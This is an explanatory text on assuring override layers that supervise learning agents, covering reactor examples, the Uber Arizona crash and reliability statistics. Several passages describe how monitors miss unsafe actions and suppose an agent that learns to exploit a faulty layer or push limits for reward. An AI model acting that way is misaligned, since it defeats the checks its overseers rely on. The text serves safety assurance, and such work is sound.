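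A coding standard sets rules for writing programs, such as a ban on language features that often cause errors. Formal methods express requirements in mathematical notation, so engineers can prove statements about them.

The assessor must also be more independent at higher levels. At SIL 1, a colleague who did not work on the design may assess it, while SIL 4 requires a separate organisation. At SIL 2, the assessor may be an independent person or an independent department, depending partly on how new and complex the design is. An override layer for a learning agent is new enough to justify an independent department.

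The standard's term for the result is *systematic capability*, a measure from 1 to 4 of the confidence that a component meets the requirements on systematic failure for the matching SIL. An override program with a systematic capability of 2 can serve in a SIL 2 function if the plant uses it as the program's safety manual directs. A supplier can justify the rating by following the prescribed methods, by showing that the component is proven in use, or, for existing software, by assembling equivalent evidence afterwards. Proof from use with a conventional controller is hard to apply to use with an agent, because years of success reveal little about faults that only the agent's commands would expose.

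Two components can together reach one level higher than either could alone if they are sufficiently independent. Two copies of the same program aren't, because they have the same faults. Two teams that write different programs from one specification avoid sharing coding errors, but both programs will contain any error in the specification.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that this approach relies on engineers examining a system's design and construction until they have good reason to believe it contains few or no faults, and then predicting that it will rarely fail. Fewer faults do make failure less likely, but this reasoning doesn't give a precise failure rate. The target failure probability is ten times lower for SIL 3 than for SIL 2, and the methods are stricter, but no measurement establishes that the extra inspections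 and tests remove nine tenths of the remaining failures.

### Faults in the specification

The first section's breakdown by life-cycle phase is based on incidents that predate IEC 61508. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) reuses the analysis from the 1995 edition unchanged, although HSE considers the findings still valid. Specification errors were the largest group, at 44%. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, the booklet covers 22 of the 34 incidents only in summary.

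The 44% represents about 15 of the 34 incidents. Even if those 34 were a random sample, the true share could be from about 29% to 61%. The study can't show whether IEC 61508 has since reduced specification errors, and it contains no evidence about learning agents. It does give a good reason to examine the specification first, especially since most later checks, such as code inspections and tests, compare the program with the specification and so cannot reveal errors in the specification itself.

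*Chapter 33. Control*, from the accident collection *What Went Wrong?*, describes an error in an alarm's specification. A plant's firefighting water supply had an alarm that sounded if the pressure fell, so that staff could switch to another supply. Someone shut off the water by mistake, but pressure trapped in the line kept the alarm silent. The designers had specified an alarm for low pressure, but staff needed to know whether water was available.

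The reactor could have a similar fault. Its specification requires a thermometer accurate to within 1.5 °C, and the thermometer may meet this requirement at its own location. But if the stirrer stops, the liquid near the heater can become much hotter than the liquid around the thermometer. Writing the requirement mathematically would not reveal this problem, because the requirement is consistent and precise. A reviewer who knows the vessel might ask what happens without stirring, and the engineer could then add loss of stirring as a separate condition for cutting the heater.

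### A fouled reactor

The 166.5 °C rule relies on the cooling taking effect within five minutes. Suppose deposits build up in the cooling system over two years and lengthen this delay to eight minutes. The thermometer, program, relay and valve would all still meet their specifications.

| Step | Clean cooling system | Fouled cooling system |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reading at which the layer permits heating | 166.5 °C | 166.5 °C |
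| Thermometer may read low | +1.5 °C | +1.5 °C |
| Rise during the permitted minute of heating | +2 °C | +2 °C |
| Rise before the cooling takes effect | +10 °C | +16 °C |
| Highest temperature | 180 °C | 186 °C |

To keep the temperature at or below 180 °C, the layer would have to stop heating at a reading of 160.5 °C.

The fault can stay hidden for a long time because the rule assumes the fastest possible rise. If the temperature rises by 1 °C a minute, the fouled reactor peaks at 177 °C. It exceeds 180 °C only if the rise is faster than about 1.3 °C a minute, assuming the thermometer reads low by the full 1.5 °C. A conventional controller might seldom heat the vessel that fast near the limit, but an agent may learn to if doing so earns more reward.

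Fouling also weakens the automatic shutdown at 180 °C if it relies on the same cooling system. With a clean system and a thermometer error of 1.5 °C, the shutdown lets the temperature reach at most 191.5 °C. If fouling lengthens the delay to eight minutes, the peak is 197.5 °C, just below the 200 °C at which the reaction runs away. At ten minutes, it is 201.5 °C. An analyst who treated the override layer and the shutdown as independent because they have separate thermometers and valves would miss this common cause.

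HSE's *Control systems* guidance treats everything needed to perform a safety function as safety related, including utilities. The reactor's coolant supply and the surfaces that carry heat out of the vessel therefore need the same attention as the relay. An engineer can also check the five-minute assumption during operation by having the layer record, each time it blocks heating, how long the temperature keeps rising after the valve opens.

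Bloomfield and Rushby call checks like this *safety performance indicators*, which give early warning that a claim in the safety argument may be false. Their example is a self-driving car that should keep a metre away from pedestrians. If it often comes closer, something is wrong even if it has hit nobody. For the reactor, a delay of four and a half minutes could prompt cleaning while the rule is still valid.

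### What a proof of the program covers

Bloomfield and Rushby divide verification, which comes after engineers have validated the requirements, into three tasks: showing that the specification meets the requirements, that the program meets the specification, and that anything else in the program does no harm. Extra code can come from a library, for example, because a programmer may need one function from it but install hundreds.

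For the reactor, the first task is to prove a conditional statement:

The temperature never exceeds 180 °C if it never rises by more than 2 °C a minute, cooling takes effect within five minutes, the thermometer reads at most 1.5 °C low, and the layer blocks heating above a reading of 166.5 °C.

The second is to prove that the program blocks heating in every case the rule requires. Unlike a test, this proof covers all possible readings. Fouling makes one of the conditions in the first statement false, so that statement no longer guarantees anything about the vessel, even though both proofs remain valid. A proof about program text also assumes that the compiler translates the text correctly, that the processor executes it correctly, and that the relay responds to the signal. Engineers can verify some of these assumptions separately, but each verification relies on further assumptions.

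A proof must also use the same arithmetic as the computer. Suppose the program blocks heating if the reading is greater than 166.5 and permits it otherwise. Most computers have a special value called "not a number" for the result of an impossible calculation, such as zero divided by zero. Any greater-than comparison with this value is false, so if the sensor software produces it, the program permits heating. Tests at 160 °C and 170 °C would take both branches of the program but miss this fault, as would a proof that treats every reading as an ordinary number. Reversing the rule, so that the program permits heating only if the reading is at most 166.5, makes it block heating when the reading is not a number.

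When a shield is computed in advance, like those of Alshiekh and colleagues, engineers don't have to trust the program that computes the table of permitted actions, which may be long and hard to verify. They can write a much simpler program to check the finished table and confirm that, in the model, no permitted action can lead out of the safe region. This check catches errors in the computation but not in the model, because it uses the same model.

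### Late decisions

A correct answer can also arrive too late. Suppose other equipment overloads the network that carries the thermometer's readings, so the override program processes each reading three minutes late. The program still decides once a minute and renews the permission signal on time, so the relay detects no fault. But when the program processes a reading of 166.5 °C, the temperature may already have risen another 6 °C. The peak is then 166.5 + 1.5 + 6 + 2 + 10 = 186 °C, the same as in the fouled reactor.

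The layer can prevent this by attaching the time to each reading and refusing permission if the reading is more than ten seconds old. The temperature can still rise by a third of a degree in ten seconds, so engineers should lower the threshold to about 166.1 °C. They must also determine the longest time the program can take to decide. This is easy for a single comparison. A layer that calculates a new fail-safe trajectory at every step may take longest in the most complicated situations, which are often the dangerous ones, so it must block the action if it hasn't decided by a set deadline.

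### Guards that need learned perception

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two kinds of knowledge needed by a guard, their word for an override layer. Its *local model* describes what is around it now, and its *domain model* describes how those things behave. The reactor's local model is a single temperature reading, while its domain model contains the maximum heating rate and the cooling delay. Fouling made the domain model wrong, and old sensor messages did the same to the local model.

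*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes two kinds of hazard analysis. One looks for errors in a system's picture of the world that could lead to dangerous decisions. The other looks for decisions that would be undesirable even if that picture were perfect.

The distinction matters most when the local model comes from machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a guard that needs no learning is a *geofence*, a boundary around the airspace in which an unmanned aircraft may fly. The aircraft can have a learned controller, because a conventional navigation system detects when the aircraft is about to cross the boundary and a conventional guidance system then takes over. Engineers can verify both systems by established methods. The reactor's override layer also needs no learning, because it relies on a thermometer.

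A self-driving car is harder to guard. Engineers can write and verify a rule that forbids the car from moving into another road user's path, but applying the rule requires knowing where the road users are. This information usually comes from neural networks that interpret images and other sensor data. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that there is no adequate way yet to assure the model of the car's surroundings that these networks produce. Because "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model," they see no way yet to assure a guard that relies on it either, even if every line of the guard's own program is correct.

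National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists several sources of error in learned perception: images that are ambiguous in rain or darkness, gaps and labelling errors in the training data, and a tendency to do well on common cases at the expense of rare ones. A network may also rely on the wrong feature, as when one learned to distinguish bears from dogs by the snow in the background. Like the wrong heat-loss formula, these errors recur under the same conditions, so they are systematic failures, even though engineers often report them as an average error rate. A new location or season can change that average even if the software stays the same.

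### The Uber crash in Arizona

On 18 March 2018, a test car with an automated driving system developed by Uber struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, appears in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. It contains a record of how the system classified her and where it expected her to go:

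| Seconds before impact | Classification | Expected movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between none and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | None, but partly in the car's lane |
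| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her in time. At 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 107 metres away, more than twice the distance it needed to stop within its own braking limits. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her previous positions, so it kept treating someone steadily crossing the road as a new object that stood still or moved along a lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because the design did not provide for people who cross outside a crosswalk. The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

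If an override layer had used these predictions to block any movement into another road user's path, it would have approved everything the car did for the first four seconds, because no prediction put her in the car's way. A more accurate rule for braking distances would not have helped, nor would a second computer applying the same rule. In the HSE study's terms, much of the fault lay in the specification, which omitted a common kind of pedestrian behaviour.

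The system also responded late. When it detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and waited for the operator to act. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could cause needless hard braking. The car travelled about 19 metres during that second. The system did not warn the operator when the delay began, and she was looking down until about a second before the crash. Even after the delay, the system did not brake hard, because it was designed to do so only when it could still avoid the collision.

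The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but it was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of how the woman might have walked. According to the NTSB, the emergency braking avoided a collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are not a reliability figure, since the manufacturer ran the simulation and assumed ideal sensors, but they are still a good reason to give the guard its own sensors.

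### Limiting the trust in perception

A guard can use a cruder model of its surroundings than the controller it supervises. It can treat every solid object as an obstacle and leave extra space around it, without distinguishing cyclists from pedestrians. The guard then doesn't depend on the classification that failed in Arizona. However, the extra space causes more needless braking, and a guard that monitors only the road ahead doesn't protect against side collisions. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a choice between guards that engineers can assure but whose interventions may be too crude, and guards that act more smoothly but rely on learned perception.

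They suggest using both, as nuclear power stations do with conventional equipment. A station has a control system, a limitation system that keeps the plant within a safe range, and a shutdown system that provides the guarantee. In a car, a guard with learned perception would handle most dangerous situations early, and a simple emergency system would handle the rest. The safety claim would rest only on the simple system. Thumm and colleagues similarly placed an extra component in front of their shield. The same reservation applies here, since the cases that reach the last layer may be the hard ones.

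Multiplying the failure probabilities of two learned systems to estimate how often both fail would be a mistake, because some scenes are difficult for any system. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate that the two fail independently. Changing the task can be more effective. For example, a shuttle bus on a closed track doesn't need to recognise cyclists.

A monitor can also check whether the output of a learned system is plausible. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) tested such a monitor on a network that detected pedestrians in a driving simulator. The monitor's rule required the network to recognise any pedestrian within 30 metres with high confidence in at least 90% of frames. In 100 scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed 31 times without any internal sign of trouble, and the monitor flagged 29 of these failures. The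 monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios.

In the two missed cases, the network confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification rather than a failure of the monitor. The distinction doesn't matter for a safety claim, because the pedestrian is in equal danger either way. Two misses in 31 give a miss probability of about 6%, but with so few cases the true value could be above 20%, which is too high even for SIL 1. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that the network must never classify a true pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can check this because it records what every object is, but a monitor on the road would need another source of information to apply the rule.

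### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to treating safety as a matter of reliable components. She argues that accidents often arise from interactions between parts that each work as specified, so a system can be both reliable and unsafe. A SIL calculation adds up the failures of components, so it leaves out accidents in which no component fails.

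Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many serious accidents are of this kind, including Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 crashes. The Arizona crash fits the description in part. Uber's system delayed braking to avoid false alarms and relied on the operator during the delay, but did not alert her. Volvo's system switched itself off to avoid interfering with Uber's. Each decision had a reason, but together they left only the operator to stop the car. However, one part of the arrangement did fail. The operator was not doing her job, and her phone was streaming a television programme.

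The usual reply is that hazard analysis comes before the SIL calculation. The National Academies list it as the first step of a functional safety assessment, ahead of risk assessment and safety requirements. At that stage, analysts are supposed to look for dangerous interactions as well as broken parts, and they can use Leveson's own method, *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA). With it, they examine how each control action could be unsafe in its context, even when every component works. The SIL then applies only to a safety function that the analysis has found to be the right one.

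This reply defends the standard, which never offered the SIL as a complete measure of safety. It defends an individual rating less well, because the rating looks the same whether the hazard analysis was thorough or careless. Bloomfield and Rushby cite researchers who applied STPA to two learned systems, one for monitoring prescriptions and one for recognising faces in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both. They also caution that even the best methods of hazard analysis are imperfect.

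A learning agent makes the analysis harder because it can bring the plant into states that no analyst listed. Analysts rely on their knowledge of how people and conventional controllers run a reactor. Suppose the agent finds that swinging the temperature rapidly between 150 °C and 166 °C gives slightly more product. The override layer never intervenes, because the reading stays below 166.5 °C. After some months, repeated expansion and contraction crack the vessel wall. The SIL calculation was correct, but nobody had specified a function that limits temperature swings.

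Even so, analysts can do without a list of every state if they have a complete list of the ways the equipment can cause harm, and limits that hold for everything the agent can do. The 166.5 °C rule, for example, works in states nobody foresaw, provided that the heating rate, cooling delay and thermometer error stay within their limits there. A careful team can come close to meeting both requirements for a reactor with one heater and one coolant valve, but not for a system on a public road. McDermid and colleagues think that hazards in complex surroundings can realistically be identified only scenario by scenario, which leaves open whether the scenarios are sufficient. They also think it unrealistic to assume that an autonomous system always stays within the conditions its designers intended, and want designers to plan for safe behaviour outside them.

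Engineers can strengthen the reply by confining the agent to the conditions the analysts examined. For the reactor, they could set ranges for temperature, pressure, coolant flow and the speed and number of temperature swings, and return control to the conventional controller whenever any of these leaves its range. The agent would lose some of its advantage, since the profitable states may be the unfamiliar ones. The ranges also protect only against unusual values of measured quantities. If the agent's operation made a corrosive by-product build up undetected, every reading could stay within its range while the vessel wall grew thinner.

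## Estimating how many unsafe actions get through

Reviews, proofs and hazard analysis remove faults from the override layer, but checking it against the reactor's risk budget also requires an estimate of the probability that it misses an unsafe proposal. The permitted miss probability is 0.0002 if the agent makes ten unsafe proposals a year, and about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ if it makes one an hour. The most direct way to test whether the layer meets such a limit is to give it unsafe proposals and count how many get through.

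### Counting demands without a miss

Suppose the layer misses each unsafe proposal with the same probability p, whatever happened before. It then blocks n proposals in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show that p is below some limit, an engineer makes the test so long that a layer exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of finishing it without a miss:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Solving for n gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when p is small. After 3/p demands without a miss, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the miss probability is at most p.

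| Unsafe proposals | Permitted miss probability | Demands needed without a miss | Time to collect them at one plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten a year | 0.0002 | 15,000 | 1,500 years |
| One a day | 0.0000055 | 550,000 | 1,500 years |
| One an hour | 0.00000023 | 13 million | 1,500 years |

The time is the same in every row because a higher demand rate produces test cases faster but lowers the permitted miss probability by the same factor. The plant therefore can't provide the evidence, but a simulator might. In 1,500 simulated years, the agent issues about 4.7 billion commands. At a thousandth of a second per command, the test takes 55 days on one computer, or less than three days on twenty.

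With a target like 0.0002, one miss raises the number of demands needed only from 15,000 to about 24,000, so Bloomfield and Rushby go too far for such targets when they call the number of tests needed after a failure astronomical. The larger problem is that engineers will want to correct the fault behind the miss, and the test must then start again because the corrected program is a new program.

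### What the test has to reproduce

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) consider random testing feasible for failure probabilities down to about 0.0001. The reactor's 0.0002 is just within this range, while 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ is more than 400 times below that limit. The conditions that make the tests valid are a bigger obstacle than the number of tests.

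The test cases must come from the real *demand profile*, the distribution of situations and proposed actions that the layer handles in use. Random commands don't follow this profile. Most of the unsafe ones would be grossly unsafe, such as full heat at 175 °C, and any layer would block them. A trained agent's unsafe proposals are more likely to lie close to the limit, where a small error in the rule can let them through.

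The estimate also depends on correctly judging whether each command that passed was safe. In a simulator, that judgment comes from the reactor model. If cooling in the model always takes effect within five minutes, as the layer's rule assumes, the layer can block 13 million unsafe proposals without a recorded miss and still fail in the fouled reactor. The simulator would need cooling delays measured at the plant, including at the end of a cleaning cycle.

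The layer and the agent must stay the same throughout the test, and the demands must be independent. If the coolant flow is low for an hour and the agent makes nearly the same unsafe proposal every minute, the layer will probably block all sixty or miss all sixty, so together they provide little more evidence than one demand. A test of 15,000 proposals from 250 such hours would then support a bound of about 3/250, or 0.012, instead of 0.0002. Salako (2022) warns in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to seriously misplaced confidence.

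### Testing for very low rates

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) calculates how long life-critical systems would have to be tested. If the chance of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion, the system must run for about ten billion hours on average before it fails. The first failure would take about 1.14 million years to appear with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

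Correcting faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement can also take too long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 between the removal of the first fault and the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

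Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that often no one can meet the most demanding requirements, and even more often no one can demonstrate that they have been met. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that the immediate trigger for this argument was a requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for some systems.

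Testing the reactor's layer may still be possible despite these results. Butler and Finelli allow for slow systems that can be tested much faster than they operate, and a layer that checks one command every ten seconds is far slower than a flight control system that processes ten inputs a second. But their results count against assuming that every command is unsafe, because a test would then need 4.7 billion independent unsafe proposals, all judged correctly.

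### Adding prior confidence in the design

The zero-failure rule uses only the layer's test results. Bayesian inference can also use what an engineer learns from reviewing the design and proving the program correct. It starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible value of the miss probability, and updates it with the test results. The prior is hard to choose because nobody can say how likely a miss probability of 10⁻⁵ is compared with one of 10⁻⁶.

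*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires the assessor to state only a few beliefs, such as 95% confidence that the layer has no faults. The method then uses whichever prior gives the worst result among all those that fit these beliefs (*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, 2022). *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives such worst-case probabilities for software that must operate without failure in future.

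For the reactor, let θ be the assessor's confidence that the layer has no faults and n the number of demands it has handled without a miss. If the layer does have a fault, let its miss probability be p. The average miss probability, taking both possibilities into account, is then

(1 − θ) p (1 − p)ⁿ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The worst p is close to 1/n, because a fault that caused misses much more often would probably have shown up in the test, and one that caused them much less often would do little harm. With θ = 0.95, the worst average is about 0.019/n. The next table shows how many failure-free demands are needed to bring this average down to the reactor's two targets.

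| Prior confidence that the layer has no faults | Demands for 0.0002 | Demands for 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,400 | 1.2 million |
| 90% | 200 | 170,000 |
| 95% | 95 | 83,000 |

These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 15,000 and 13 million, which gave an upper limit with 95% confidence. The average is the right quantity for the risk budget, though, and it needs far fewer tests. That reduction comes entirely from θ. An assessor who is 95% confident when only 50% is justified requires 95 demands instead of 1,400.

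Bloomfield and Rushby give a rule of thumb for the same method. If an assessor is 95% confident beforehand that a system has no faults, and the system then runs for n hours without failure, it is likely to run for another 10n. Without any prior knowledge, the chance of even another n hours is only about one half. With the 95% prior, the probability of running the further 10n hours without failure is about 96% in the worst case. It was already at least 95% before the test, because a system without faults never fails, so the test adds about one percentage point to the assessor's initial confidence.

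The method is therefore only as reliable as the evidence for the prior. For conventional software, assessors can draw on decades of experience with similar programs developed in similar ways, but they have little such experience with layers that supervise learning agents. The large share of specification errors in the HSE incident study is a reason not to set the prior too high.

### Evidence from early operation

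Bloomfield and Rushby combine the tenfold rule with a procedure called *bootstrapping*. Suppose a product line needs assurance for 10⁹ hours over its whole life. In the first year, the few copies in service run for perhaps 10⁵ hours in total. By the tenfold rule, 10⁴ hours of failure-free testing are enough for that year, and ten copies can complete them in six weeks. If the first year passes without failure, its 10⁵ hours support the next 10⁶, and so on as the number of copies grows.

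Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars, criticises bootstrapping when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts it when the prior confidence is well justified. He also objects that it exposes early users to more risk, because assessors know less about the system in its first year than in its tenth.

Bloomfield and Rushby agree that the estimated risk is higher at first, but argue that accepting it is ethical because it is low enough from the beginning. In the terms of British safety law, the initial risk is tolerable, and operating experience then reduces the estimate further. This argument works if testing before the first year is enough on its own to show that the layer meets that year's target. It would not justify putting a layer with an estimated miss probability of 0.002 into service in the hope that experience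 will lower the estimate to 0.0002.

Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps operating after a fault appears and some repairs are imperfect. The model describes aviation reasonably well, since investigators examine every incident and regulators can order corrections, but a company with a single reactor has no fleet to learn from.

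Bootstrapping also works only if the future resembles the past. Software updates and changes in the environment can break that condition, so a year without missing an unsafe action from one version of the agent is weaker evidence of how well the component will block the next version's unsafe actions.

### Why the agent and the layer fail together

To avoid long tests, an analyst might treat the agent and the override layer as two barriers and multiply their failure rates, which is valid only if the two fail independently. For example, if the agent chooses badly in one situation in 200, and the layer would pass a bad choice in one situation in 200, the estimate is one accident in 40,000 situations.

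Suppose that 1% of situations are hard, for instance because the coolant flow is low and both the agent's simulator and the layer's program use the wrong formula for heat loss. In the hard situations, each of them fails half of the time, and in all others neither ever fails. Each then fails in one situation in 200 on average. But both fail in a quarter of the hard situations, which is one situation in 400 and a hundred times more often than the multiplication suggests. Littlewood and Rushby write the probability of a joint failure as

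p₁p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two average failure probabilities. Here θ₁ and θ₂ measure how likely each component is to fail in a given situation, and the covariance is positive if the same situations are hard for both.

Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. Each version failed on 0.07% of inputs on average. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and the researchers rejected independence with 99% confidence.

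A test that finds no joint failures can't establish independence at the failure rates that matter. In Butler and Finelli's example, each of several versions fails about once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, joint failures would occur about once in ten billion hours. If joint failures actually occur once in ten million hours, a hundred-year test will most likely record none. The analyst would conclude that the versions are independent and underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of about a thousand.

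The risk budget for the reactor doesn't need to assume independence, because the miss probability is the fraction of the agent's unsafe proposals that get through. If engineers measure that fraction on the agent's proposals, it already includes the dependence. If they measure it on unsafe commands from the old controller or on invented examples, they implicitly assume independence.

### A layer that may have no faults

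Littlewood and Rushby found another way around the problem. Their idea arose from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system was required to have a PFD of 0.001. It has about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and so much simpler that one could plausibly claim, though not with certainty, that its design has no faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a component *possibly perfect*.

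Applied to the agent and the override layer, their argument distinguishes four cases:

| | Layer has no faults | Layer has a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts safely | No accident | No accident |
| Agent proposes an unsafe action | No accident | Assume an accident |

The assumption in the last cell is deliberately harsh, since a faulty layer would still block many unsafe actions. An accident then requires the agent to err and the layer to have a fault. Whether the layer has a fault is a fixed fact about it, the same in every situation. It therefore gives no information about whether the agent will err on this particular occasion, and the engineer may multiply:

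P(accident) ≤ p_A × p_B

Here p_A is the probability that the agent proposes an unsafe action on a given occasion, and p_B is the probability that the layer has any fault. They can be multiplied because whether the layer has a fault doesn't depend on the situation. Multiplying p_A by the probability that the layer fails on that occasion would not work, because the agent and the layer both tend to fail in hard situations.

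Suppose the agent mishandles one in a hundred disturbances, such as sudden drops in coolant flow, and the assessor puts the chance of a fault in the layer at 5%. The probability of an accident per disturbance is at most 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. With four disturbances a year, this comes to at most 0.002 accidents a year, which leaves none of the reactor's budget for hardware failures. Littlewood and Rushby leave hardware out of the calculation for simplicity.

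They also extend the analysis to failures in which a second system causes harm by acting when it should not. Such failures matter for the reactor if unreacted material can build up during unnecessary cooling.

### When the demand profile changes

Suppose a layer misses 0.4% of unsafe proposals when the coolant flow is low and none at other times. If 5% of the agent's unsafe proposals come at low flow, the overall miss probability is 0.0002 and the layer meets its target. After retraining, the agent might make half of its unsafe proposals at low flow. The unchanged layer would then have a miss probability of 0.002, ten times the target.

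A single average hides this weakness. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, argue that one global failure probability rarely suits learned components because their performance depends strongly on context. Their method divides the operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night with strong wind, estimates the failure probability separately for each, and weights the estimates by how often each situation occurs. They applied it to a system that detects people and vehicles in road images, and report that it exposed weak spots and gaps in the data that a single average had hidden.

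For the reactor, a test of 15,000 demands would include about 750 at low flow. Even with no misses, those 750 would support an upper bound of only 3/750, or 0.004, on the miss rate at low flow. With separate estimates like this, the engineer could see where more tests are needed and recalculate the average when the profile changes. This helps only with situations that someone has thought to separate. If the weakness depends on the combination of low flow and an ageing catalyst, and nobody records the catalyst's age, the low-flow estimate is still an average over catalyst ages and can shift when they change.

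A layer without faults blocks every unsafe action, whichever ones the agent proposes and however often. If the assessor is right that the chance of a fault is 5%, the probability that the layer ever lets a runaway start is at most 0.05, even if the agent errs every hour. If operators remove the agent after the first runaway, this averages at most 0.002 runaways a year over a plant life of 25 years. The average understates the early risk, because an agent that errs every hour may expose a fault in the first week.

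For an agent that keeps changing, this kind of claim is better than a measured miss probability, but it is harder to justify. The layer must be simple enough for engineers to examine completely. The 166.5 °C rule is plausibly that simple, but a program that predicts the course of the reaction at every step probably isn't. A single failure in testing refutes the claim, and Littlewood and Rushby say the whole component must then be replaced.

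The specification must also be right. Littlewood and Rushby define perfection as the absence of critical failures in operation, not as agreement with a written specification. The layer in the fouled reactor is therefore imperfect, even though its program follows the 166.5 °C rule exactly.

A mistake about the cooling delay can affect the agent as well, if its simulator contains the same figure. Littlewood and Rushby allow for such shared mistakes with an extra term:

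P(accident) ≤ C + p_A × p_B

C is the assessor's probability that both components fail because of a fault they share. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 10⁻⁵ as a plausible value for two systems that share almost nothing except their top-level safety requirements. In the example, this would hardly change the 0.0005. But an agent and a layer that share a model of the reactor have much more in common, and a C of 0.001 would triple the total. C also covers faults in shared sensor processing. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident that resulted from a poor algorithm for filtering false spikes out of sensor data, in software that had no backup of a different design.

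C also has to cover the possibility that the assessor's beliefs about p_A and p_B are linked. The multiplication is exact if both values are known, but the assessor has only beliefs about them. Suppose the assessor thinks it equally likely that the project team was good, with p_A = 0.001 and p_B = 0.01, or poor, with p_A = 0.019 and p_B = 0.09. The averages are still 0.01 and 0.05, but the average of the products is 0.00086 instead of 0.0005. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues return to these linked beliefs in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, for a component they call "quasi-perfect".

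The argument also assumes that p_A is fixed, but an agent that trains behind a faulty layer may learn to exploit the fault. If the agent mishandles one disturbance in a hundred behind a layer without faults and one in ten behind a faulty one, the right bound is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, not 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. Engineers can freeze the agent before measuring p_A, or set p_A to 1 and rely on p_B alone.

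### Override layers that learn

If the override layer has itself learned to recognise unsafe actions, the calculation must include its errors, because nobody can plausibly claim that a large neural network has no faults. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, propose counting these errors towards the limit on random hardware failures. They argue that machine learning is a form of statistics, comparable to fitting a line to data, so some wrong decisions are to be expected. Assessors should treat the learned component as a mathematical model with a calculated error probability, and hardware failures must stay within the rest of the limit.

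Their example is a program that sorts objects into two classes by one measured value. An override layer could work the same way, giving every command a danger score and blocking those that score above a threshold z. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a mean of 0 for safe commands and 6 for unsafe ones, the layer misses an unsafe command with probability Φ(z − 6), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It wrongly blocks a fraction 1 − Φ(z) of safe commands.

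| Target miss probability | Threshold z | Safe commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 2.46 | 0.7% |
| 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.96 | 17% |

The calculation depends on the extreme tail of the distribution, where there are hardly any data. If one unsafe command in 10,000 comes from a kind of situation missing from the training data and gets a score near 0, the miss probability is at least about 0.0001, even if the formula gives a lower figure. Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because it assumes that the true distributions are known. They require training data that represent the conditions of use, and either perfect classification of those data or a reliable calculation of the error probability.

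Counting the network's errors in the budget is sensible, because a missed command can start a runaway whatever caused the miss. Treating the errors as random is riskier, because redundancy reduces random failures, such as those of a valve, but a second copy of a network makes the same mistakes as the first. The error probability also changes with the demand profile, so a share of the budget that is sufficient now may be too small after the agent's next round of training.

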